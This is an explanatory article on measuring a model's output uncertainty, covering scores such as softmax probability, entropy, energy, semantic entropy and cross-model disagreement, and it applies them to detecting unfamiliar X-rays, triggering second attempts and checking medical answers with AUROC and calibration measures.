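# Using a Model's Output Uncertainty to Detect Unfamiliar Inputs, Trigger Self-Correction and Assess Medical Reasoning

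## What output uncertainty is and the three questions it is asked to answer

Output uncertainty is the degree to which a machine-learning model spreads its probability over several possible outputs instead of putting nearly all of it on one. Many models produce these probabilities by default. An image classifier gives one to each label, and a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) gives one to each word or piece of a word that could come next. The full set of probabilities for one input is called the output distribution. An engineer can use it to compute an uncertainty score, a number that rises as the model becomes less certain. The simplest score uses only the highest probability, while entropy, another score, uses all of them.

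Output uncertainty is appealing partly because the simplest scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that other ways of checking an answer often need a web search or a second model. So people have tried the same scores on several jobs that are less alike than they look: spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data, deciding when a language model should try a question again, and judging whether to trust a medical answer.

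### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a picture, its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. Logits can be any real number, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. A function with the name softmax does the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and the sum runs over all the options. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with four options, in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The options keep the same ranking, and the one with the highest probability is normally the prediction.

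Softmax divides by a total that covers only the listed options, so the probabilities add up to one even when the right answer is not on the list. A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" has to split all the probability between those two, whatever the picture shows. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards any information about the input that their overall level carried. Adding five to all four logits in the textbook case still gives .44, .33, .15 and .08.

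Some classifiers don't use softmax. A patient can have two lung conditions at once, so it makes little sense to require the probabilities of different findings on a chest X-ray to sum to 1. The classifier that Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) study in *A knee cannot have lung disease* instead applies a sigmoid function to each logit, which gives each finding a separate probability between 0 and 1.

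A language model applies softmax to a much longer list. Its options are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its input is the text so far. The four logits above come from a simplified example with a four-word vocabulary and the input "So long and thanks for". The word "all" gets a probability of .44, "the" gets .33, and "your" and "that" share the remaining .23. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the most likely next token is "the", at .77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

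The output also depends on how the system picks each token. Always taking the most probable token gives the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and 0.1 raises it to .95. The model is the same in each case, so a probability of .95 means little to someone who does not know the temperature.

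Uncertainty is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. A classifier gives one distribution over a known list, while a language model gives a new distribution at every token, and nobody can list all the complete answers it might produce. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the capital of Scotland as an example. One run might produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", another "It is Edinburgh", and a third "Glasgow". These are three strings of tokens but only two answers, so a score that counts the two Edinburgh responses as separate answers will overstate the uncertainty.

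Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. A researcher can read off the next-token probabilities for A, B, C and D, ignore all other tokens, and treat the language model as a four-way classifier. Much research on uncertainty uses them, probably partly because they are convenient, but doctors and patients rarely ask questions with four answer options.

### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

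Suppose a friend asks you whether a coin will land heads, and then whether the pharmacy round the corner opens on Sundays. You might say fifty-fifty both times. Studying past tosses won't improve your guess about the coin, because that uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing itself. Your uncertainty about the pharmacy is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and reading the sign on the door would remove it.

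Language models have both kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguous sentences cause aleatoric uncertainty, as do labels on which human annotators disagreed. Kang and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language it has hardly seen. Training on more text in that language would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but more text would not reveal which meaning the writer of an ambiguous sentence intended.

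Textbooks usually add that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and epistemic uncertainty is reducible. This is roughly right, but whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what information is available. For example, no expert may be able to interpret a shadow from a single chest X-ray, but a later CT scan may show what it is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a more basic criticism, that researchers use each term for several distinct mathematical quantities and then treat those quantities as interchangeable. Herbold and Lemmerich leave the distinction out of their framework because it is not always clear and makes no difference for many practical purposes.

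The distinction still matters here because it explains why "fifty-fifty" is poor guidance about what to do next. It is sensible to go and look when the question is about the pharmacy, but no similar step would help with the coin.

### Two meanings of "distributional uncertainty"

Here, "distributional uncertainty" is used broadly to mean any uncertainty read from a model's output distribution. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) introduced a narrower sense of the term, which covers only uncertainty caused by a mismatch between the training data and the data the model meets afterwards.

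"Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks" distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is a "known-unknown": the model has had plenty of similar inputs in training and can be confident that this one is hard to classify. Distributional uncertainty is an "unknown-unknown", because the model never had inputs of this sort in training. An ordinary classifier may spread its probability evenly in either of the last two cases, so its output alone does not show which one has occurred. For this reason, the paper introduces a new type of network, the prior network, to represent distributional uncertainty separately.

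These terms vary between papers. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) switched to "knowledge uncertainty" and gave "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses "distributional aleatoric uncertainty" for an entropy of the model's predictions, which applies the word "distributional" to the kind of uncertainty that the 2018 paper had distinguished from distributional uncertainty.

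The distinction matters because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute uncertainty in the broad sense. The narrow sense refers to something that has happened to the input, which the probabilities may not show.

### The three questions

**Is this input unlike the training data?** A model's test results describe its performance on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from the same source as its training data. For an out-of-distribution input, one from somewhere else, those results promise nothing. Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019), who built a free chest X-ray tool and described it in *Chester*, compare the situation to a radiologist who receives an image from outside their speciality. The radiologist should decline to give a diagnosis, and so should the software. (Chester decides by testing how well a second network can reconstruct the image, so output uncertainty is only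 one candidate for the job.)

Medical inputs can be "unlike" the training data in several ways. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) includes images unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest model; badly prepared images, such as a blurred one or a side view where the model expects a frontal one; and diseases missing from the training data. Non-medical photographs do not normally end up in a radiology archive. Wollek and colleagues regard misfiled X-rays as the realistic danger, since hospital staff label images by hand and sometimes get the body part wrong.

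Using output uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on the model being less certain which label to assign to them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this confuses doubt about which known label fits with whether the input came from a different source than the training data. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. It can also be uncertain about an ordinary image that resembles its training data but is hard to label.

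**Would a second attempt improve this answer?** This question mostly concerns language models, because a standard classifier run twice on the same image returns the same numbers. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) computes the entropy and top probability of a model's first answer and asks the model again only when these indicate enough uncertainty. A second attempt is worthwhile if it tends to turn wrong answers into right ones and seldom does the opposite. High uncertainty doesn't guarantee that, since a model that lacks the relevant fact on the first attempt will usually lack it on the second. A confident mistake may also never trigger a second attempt, a key limitation acknowledged in the paper.

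**Can this medical answer be trusted?** *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), which studies confidence estimation in medical consultation, is one example of work on this question. A doctor or patient wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, and whether that is good enough to act on. The model's probability is useful for this only if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Softmax does not ensure this. Whether a probability is good enough also depends on the stakes, since a one-in-ten chance of error that is tolerable in a quiz is alarming in a drug dose.

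*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision someone has to make and the consequences of getting it wrong, so two people with different decisions may well need different measures. This helps to explain why one number is hard to use for all three purposes, since rejecting an image, running a language model again and sending a patient to a specialist are very different decisions.

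### One score, different answers

Take an imaginary chest X-ray classifier with two labels, "normal" and "abnormal", that share their probability through softmax. Several images arrive, and for each one the classifier gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.90. With only two labels, "normal" must get 0.10 every time, so the output distributions are identical and no cleverer score computed from them could tell the images apart. (With more labels, different scores can disagree. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a foot X-ray that a chest model labeled "No finding". The entropy score let it through, while the top probability was low enough to reject it.)

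One of the images is a photograph of a dog. It is clearly unlike the training data, and the classifier's label for it is not trustworthy. Running the classifier again would not help, because it can only output "normal" or "abnormal".

Another is a real chest X-ray that is hard to read. Models can be confident even about these. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* shows an image that two radiologists labeled normal and two labeled abnormal, to which the model gave an abnormality score of 0.904. An image like this is a familiar kind of input. The model's label could be right, but the score makes the case seem far more settled than it is. Rereading the same film probably won't settle much, since four specialists split evenly on it, and a further scan or the patient's history would help more.

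A classifier can also misread a clear X-ray of a healthy chest, even though the input is familiar. A second attempt might help in this case, because the image contains the correct answer, but it would have to differ from the first, for example by using a language model that can examine images and reason about them. However, a rule that triggers second attempts only when confidence is low would probably miss this error.

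Hopefully, most X-rays that score 0.90 show abnormal chests that the classifier has labelled correctly. These need no rejection or second attempt, and a doctor would be right to believe the label.

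## Computing an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score can come from a single run of a model, repeated runs of the same model, or a comparison of several models. Extra runs take more compute, but they can reveal uncertainty that a single output distribution does not show. Some scores need only the text of an answer, while others need numbers from the model that many companies don't release.

### Scores from one distribution

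Researchers call the highest probability in the distribution the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Kang and colleagues subtract it from one, so that the score rises with uncertainty:

$$U_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

The formula for entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when all $K$ options are equally likely. The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats.

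MSP and entropy can disagree. Suppose a model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 for patient A, and 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 for patient B. Going by MSP, the model is less certain about patient B, whose top diagnosis has only 0.49. But the entropy is about 0.94 nats for patient A and 0.79 for patient B, which reverses the order. Patient B's case is close to a coin flip between two diagnoses, while patient A's has a clear favourite and three alternatives that all remain possible. MSP is the better choice if someone wants to know whether the top diagnosis is right. Entropy may be better if a doctor wants to know how much is left to rule out. (With only two options the two scores always agree on the order.)

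Entropies are hard to compare when the number of options changes. A value of 0.69 nats is the maximum for two options but only half the maximum for four. Normalised entropy divides $H$ by $\log K$, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Patient A's score becomes 0.68 and patient B's becomes 0.57.

The maximum logit, which is simply the largest raw score, keeps the overall level that softmax discards, and low values count as uncertain. Energy also keeps it, and combines all the raw scores:

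$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Higher energy is treated as a sign of greater uncertainty. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 0 and 0, with about 0.987 on the top option, so MSP and entropy cannot separate them. Their energies, however, are about −10.01 and −5.01. Because $\log p_i = z_i + E$, softmax in effect adds the energy to every logit, and the energy cannot be recovered from the probabilities. Researchers mostly use energy and the maximum logit to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that familiar ones produce larger logits.

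### Scores for a written answer

A score for a whole written answer has to combine the distributions from all its tokens. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" had a probability of .44 and "the" then had .77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of about .34. Its logarithm, −1.08, is the sequence log-likelihood.

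Long answers do badly on this score whatever they contain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets 0.35 and a thirty-token answer gets 0.04, although the model was equally sure at each step. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Both answers now have a perplexity of 1.11. A model that is completely certain of every token has a perplexity of 1, and one that chooses between two equally likely tokens each time has a perplexity of 2.

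Averaging can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a thirty-token answer about a drug, assigning a probability of 0.99 to 29 of the tokens and 0.3 to the dose. The answer's perplexity is 1.05, so it looks more certain than the answers above. An engineer could use the lowest token probability instead, but that would also flag answers that contain an unusual but harmless word.

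Mean token entropy averages the entropy at each position rather than the log-probability of the token the system picked. In the four-word example, the entropy at the first position is 1.21 nats whichever word the system picks, while perplexity would change a lot depending on whether it picked the word with probability .44 or the one with probability .08.

None of these scores separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. A model that reliably names the capital of Scotland may still split its probability between starting the answer with "The" and "It".

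### Sampling several answers

One way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the same question several times and check whether the final answers agree. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five samples at a temperature of 0.7. A program extracts the final answer, such as a number or an option letter, from each response and treats "26" and "26.00" as the same. The score is the entropy of the shares of samples giving each answer. Five identical answers give zero, a 4–1 split gives 0.50 nats, a 3–2 split gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61.

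The test used 130 prompts and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Success was measured by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made few errors to detect, to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By type of task, it was 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, 0.68 for mathematical reasoning, and 0.96 for instructions such as "write a sentence without any digits". The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because, for those instructions, the program reduced each response to whether it met the constraint, which is the same check that decides whether the response is correct. A user who can run that check has little need for an uncertainty score.

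Comparing answers directly works when they are numbers or letters. Free text needs something that can recognise a paraphrase, which is the purpose of semantic entropy. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

1. **Sample.** The system puts the same question to the model several times, typically ten, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers can vary.
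2. **Test entailment both ways.** One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever it is. A smaller language model judges each pair of answers in both directions. "A blood clot in the lung" and "a pulmonary embolism" entail each other. "A blood clot in the lung" also entails "a blood clot", but a blood clot could be in the leg, so that pair fails.
3. **Cluster.** Answers that entail each other go into one group, which stands for one meaning.
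4. **Sum.** Each group $C_k$ gets a probability, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_k p(C_k) \log p(C_k)$$

If token probabilities are available, the system calculates $p(C_k)$ by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and dividing by the total for all the sampled answers. Otherwise, it uses the group's share of the samples. Suppose six of ten sampled diagnoses mean a heart attack, three mean a pulmonary embolism and one means a panic attack. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of about 0.90 nats. If all ten answers were worded differently and each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

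McCabe and colleagues found that the counting version stays very close on average to the version that uses token probabilities, so a user who sees only text loses little.

Arana and colleagues report that plain answer agreement does about as well as semantic entropy. But their test can't really settle this, because their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match instead of using an entailment model. When the answers are numbers or letters, that is practically the same calculation as answer agreement.

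### Where semantic entropy goes wrong

Ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could produce. McCabe and colleagues considered a simple case in which a few meanings are common and the rest are increasingly rare. With more than four meanings, ten samples should miss at least one, and the entropy estimated from them is usually too low.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. A standard solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the species that turned up only once. If many of the catches are one-offs, there are probably more species still to find. With $f_1$ one-offs among $n$ samples, the estimated coverage is $C = 1 - f_1/n$. The panic attack is the only one-off among the ten diagnoses, so coverage is 0.9, and the estimated number of meanings is 3 divided by 0.9, or about 3.3. The Chao–Shen formula, also from ecology,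 then corrects the entropy:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_k \frac{C\hat{p}_k \log (C\hat{p}_k)}{1 - (1 - C\hat{p}_k)^n}$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the observed share of meaning $k$. The numerator shrinks each share to reserve some probability for unseen meanings, and the denominator gives extra weight to rare meanings, which a small sample could easily have missed. For the ten diagnoses, the correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats.

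The Good–Turing estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second count of meanings, computed from the strength of entailment between every pair of answers. They tested the combined estimate on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, comparing each ten-sample estimate with one from a hundred samples. It had the lowest mean squared error in all twenty combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, it cut the error by more than half for every model, for example from 1.79 to 0.69 for Gemma 3.

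The corrected score estimates entropy more accurately, and it also ranked above the other versions of semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, including the version that uses token probabilities. Two estimates of the number of meanings, which don't involve calculating entropy, ranked higher still. Perhaps the exact share of samples with each meaning is too noisy to add much when there are only ten samples.

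A different problem is that longer answers produce more clusters. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that the number of clusters rises steeply with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions. Longer answers contain more details, and one differing detail is enough to break entailment in one direction. When each of ten answers ends up in its own cluster, the counting version always gives 2.30 nats, however similar the answers are. The problem can start with fairly short answers. Those from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for an older Llama model.

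Nguyen and colleagues drop the clusters and use degrees of similarity:

$$S_i = \sum_j e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau}, \qquad \text{SNNE} = -\frac{\log S_1 + \log S_2 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}$$

The function $f$ measures how similar answers $a_i$ and $a_j$ are, so $S_i$ is large when answer $i$ has close matches among the $n$ answers. The setting $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate $S_i$. For example, suppose ten answers all land in separate clusters and $\tau$ is 1. If each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.9 to the others, the score is −3.21. If its similarity to the others is 0.1 instead, the score is −2.54. Only the order of the scores matters, and the more scattered answers now correctly get the higher score.

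Nguyen and colleagues tested this score on question answering, summaries and translation, and it consistently beat semantic entropy. In a later comparison by McCabe and colleagues, it came sixth, while kernel language entropy, which Nguyen and colleagues had found weaker, shared the top places. The ranking of these methods therefore seems to depend a good deal on who runs the test. Nguyen and colleagues tested only single sentences and left answers of a paragraph or more to future work.

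Semantic entropy can also be high when the answers are varied but compatible. "In the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" don't entail each other both ways, so they count as two meanings, although a model that gives both has not contradicted itself. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, make use of the one-way entailments that semantic entropy ignores. Their method passes the probability of a general answer on to the more specific answers that entail it, and computes an entropy, IGE, over the most specific answers only. It then multiplies the result according to how many of those answers contradict each other:

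$$LGU = (1 + InS) \times IGE$$

$InS$ is the share of pairs of most-specific answers that are incompatible. Suppose a model outputs "the early 20th century" four times, "the 1920s" three times and "1926" three times. Semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, but LGU is zero because "1926" entails both other answers and so receives all the probability. If the model instead outputs "the 1920s" four times, "1926" three times and "1929" three times, semantic entropy is still 1.09. The two years each receive half the probability, which gives an IGE of 0.69. They are incompatible, so LGU is twice the IGE, or 1.39.

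Dong and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of questions and found that LGU had the best average rank, with gains over semantic entropy of up to 7.1% in AUROC. The largest gains came on questions where some of the sampled answers entailed others. But LGU is still zero if a model answers "the 1920s" nine times and "1926" once, even though the model has shown confidence only in the decade. If the question asks for a symptom of flu, "fever" and "cough" are both correct, but they still count as uncertainty because neither entails the other. The method avoids doubling the score in that case but doesn't lower it.

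### Comparing several models

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, however well the answers are clustered. A second model may give a different answer, and that disagreement is a sign that the first model could be wrong.

For classifiers, there is an exact way to separate disagreement between models from doubt within each one. Suppose $M$ models give distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same input, and $\bar{p}$ is their average. Then

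$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy on the right measures how uncertain the individual models' predictions are. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information, which measures how much the prediction depends on the choice of model. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

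Two models that answer (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) average to (0.5, 0.5), which gives a total entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. Two models that both answer (0.5, 0.5) have the same total entropy, but the mutual information is zero because each model alone also has an entropy of 0.69. It is also zero if both models answer (0.9, 0.1), even when both are wrong.

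The usual way to get several models is to build a deep ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout requires less training because it uses a single network and switches off random parts of it on each run. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales get a similar split from a single network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Neither ensembles nor dropout suits a large language model very well, because training it several times is far too expensive for most people and a user of a commercial model can't switch off parts of it.

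Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use language models that different companies have already trained. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that the team tried many more complex approaches and that this simple one worked best. It needs only the text of the answers and a function $s$ that measures how similar two answers are in meaning:

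$$AU = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between the target model's own answers}$$

$$TU = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between the target's answers and the group's}$$

$$EU = TU - AU$$

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, its $AU$ is zero. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.4 to the group's answers, the model's $TU$ is 0.6, and all of it is $EU$, the disagreement between models. If a model's answers instead have an average similarity of 0.4 both to each other and to the group's, its $TU$ is still 0.6, but its $AU$ is also 0.6, so its $EU$ is zero.

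The main experiment computed $TU$ from two answers by each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and $AU$ from ten answers by one model, so both scores used ten answers. Averaged over the five models, $TU$ had the higher AUROC on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. With larger commercial models on short factual questions, using $TU$ instead of $AU$ raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and an AUROC of 0.58 is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

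Disagreement, measured by $EU$, was most useful among the 5% of answers with the lowest $AU$, where a model was most consistent with itself. Wrong answers in this group had clearly higher $EU$ than right ones. But $EU$ alone was often a worse score than $AU$, so it works better as an addition to $AU$ than as a replacement.

Disagreement between models predicts errors best on tasks where the models mostly agree. If they all give the same answer when they are right, a difference means at least one model is wrong. But a news article can have many good summaries, so two models can summarise it differently without either being wrong. The method also fails when all the models make the same mistake, which may well happen, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

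### Before or after the reasoning

A model can look certain or uncertain depending on where in its answer we measure its uncertainty. This matters a lot for models that write out their reasoning first. Suppose a model reasons about a multiple-choice question for a page and ends with "so the answer must be B". When it then writes the final answer letter, the probability of "B" is likely to be close to 1, because the text already contains the conclusion. Any real uncertainty came earlier, when the reasoning could have gone another way.

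Suppose that half of the model's possible lines of reasoning lead to B and half to C, and that each ends with a probability of 0.99 for its own letter. The letter in any one run has an entropy of about 0.06 nats. But the probability of an answer to the question itself is an average over all the lines of reasoning $r$:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r p(r \mid \text{question})\, p(\text{answer} \mid r, \text{question})$$

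This average is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The calculation is the same as for the disagreeing models above, with lines of reasoning in place of models. The system has to repeat the reasoning from the start several times and compare the conclusions to detect this uncertainty, because drawing the final letter again from the same reasoning would produce B nearly every time.

Liang and colleagues note more generally that the information an uncertainty score captures depends on where in the model it is measured. In their illustration, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, so semantic entropy is low, but the network's internal values still show signs of uncertainty. For a question of opinion, the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings even though the answers all take the same side, so it is better to measure uncertainty over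 the answers' meanings.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on trivia, mathematics and programming, with and without written reasoning, and found that how well a score works depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Results for direct answers may therefore not apply to models that reason first, as most leading models now do.

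### Access and cost in late 2026

| Score | What the user needs | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy | Probabilities of the options | One run |
| Maximum logit, energy | Raw logits | One run |
| Sequence log-likelihood, perplexity | Probability of each token in the answer | One answer |
| Mean token entropy | Full distribution at each token | One answer |
| Answer agreement | Text | About five answers |
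| Semantic entropy | Text (token probabilities optional) | About ten answers and up to 90 entailment judgements |
| Mutual information | Probabilities from several models | One run per model, plus any extra training |
| Cross-model disagreement | Text from several models | About ten answers in total, plus similarity comparisons |

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can compute everything in the table, but most of the top half can't be computed for commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove the settings for token probabilities and temperature from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so they give no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, but the probabilities then describe the model's direct answer, which may differ from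 the answer it would reach after reasoning. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the older GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned no token probabilities when the request required a fixed output format, which someone sorting inputs into labels would want.

Anthropic accepts requests for its Claude models in OpenAI's format but ignores the setting for token probabilities, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide. It is less clear whether Google's Gemini provides token probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request for them had failed and was told that Gemini did not yet support them in OpenAI's format. The reply does not establish whether they are available in Google's own format.

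Companies that provide token probabilities normally give them only for the few most likely tokens. This is enough to compute perplexity, but entropy can only be approximated. Energy can't be computed even from the full set of probabilities, because they have already been through softmax.

Sampling still works without any of this, although the restrictions affect it too. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. This rules out the 0.7 that Arana and colleagues used, but not semantic entropy, which usually uses a temperature of 1. Anthropic's service returns one answer per request in this format, so ten samples take ten requests. If the model reasons at length, the user pays for a full chain of reasoning with every request.

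Users who can see only a model's text may not be at much of a disadvantage, because the two scores that did best overall in the tests by Ou and colleagues need no token probabilities. One is the average dissimilarity between sampled answers, which Hamidieh and colleagues call $AU$. The other is the entailment-based count of meanings, which had also ranked near the top in tests by McCabe and colleagues.

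## Checking a score and setting a threshold

An uncertainty score is only useful once someone acts on it, usually by setting a threshold and treating the cases above it differently. Before that, they need evidence that high scores go with the problem they want to catch. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the event the score should predict.
2. Collect labelled cases that resemble the ones the system will meet and that the model did not train on.
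3. Check the ranking, meaning whether cases with the event get higher scores than cases without it.
4. Check calibration, if anyone will read the score as a probability.
5. Choose a threshold.
6. Test the threshold on fresh cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

The first step matters because a score that predicts wrong answers well may not predict which of them a second attempt would correct.

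### Checking the ranking

Suppose a model answers eight questions, with the confidence shown for each answer. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence.

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.85 | wrong |
| D | 0.80 | right |
| E | 0.70 | right |
| F | 0.60 | wrong |
| G | 0.55 | right |
| H | 0.40 | wrong |

If each wrong answer is paired with each right one, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence. The three wrong answers (C, F and H) and five right ones make 15 pairs. C has lower confidence than two of the right answers, F than four, and H than all five, so AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73. A tied pair would count as half.

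With so few cases, the figure is very unstable. If C had been right, AUROC would be 0.92. Even 200 cases leave a lot of room for chance. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) ranked 200 cases by how likely they were to end in a finding of violation, and GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.851 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.90). A much simpler method based on word frequencies got 0.831, so the test can't reliably show which is better.

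AUROC covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use. Researchers who test for unfamiliar inputs therefore often also report FPR@95. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, then measure the share of out-of-distribution inputs it accepts. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

Neither measure depends on how common the event is, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose FPR@95 is 30%, and 100 of 10,000 X-rays show the wrong body part. The threshold rejects 70 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary images, so about seven in eight rejections are false alarms. For unbalanced data like this, Liang and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of alarms that are correct.

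### Checking calibration

If we halve all eight confidences, so that 0.95 becomes 0.475 and 0.40 becomes 0.20, their order stays the same and AUROC is still 0.73. But the average confidence falls from 72% to 36%, while 62.5% of the answers are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) points out that any rescaling that strictly preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a rescaling changes where the threshold should go, but not which score is better.

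Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin and $n$ is the number of answers. With two bins split at a confidence of 0.5, the upper bin has seven answers with an average confidence of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.71, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin has only H, with a gap of 0.40. The ECE is 0.09. Halving the confidences puts all eight answers in the lower bin and raises the ECE to 0.27.

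The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

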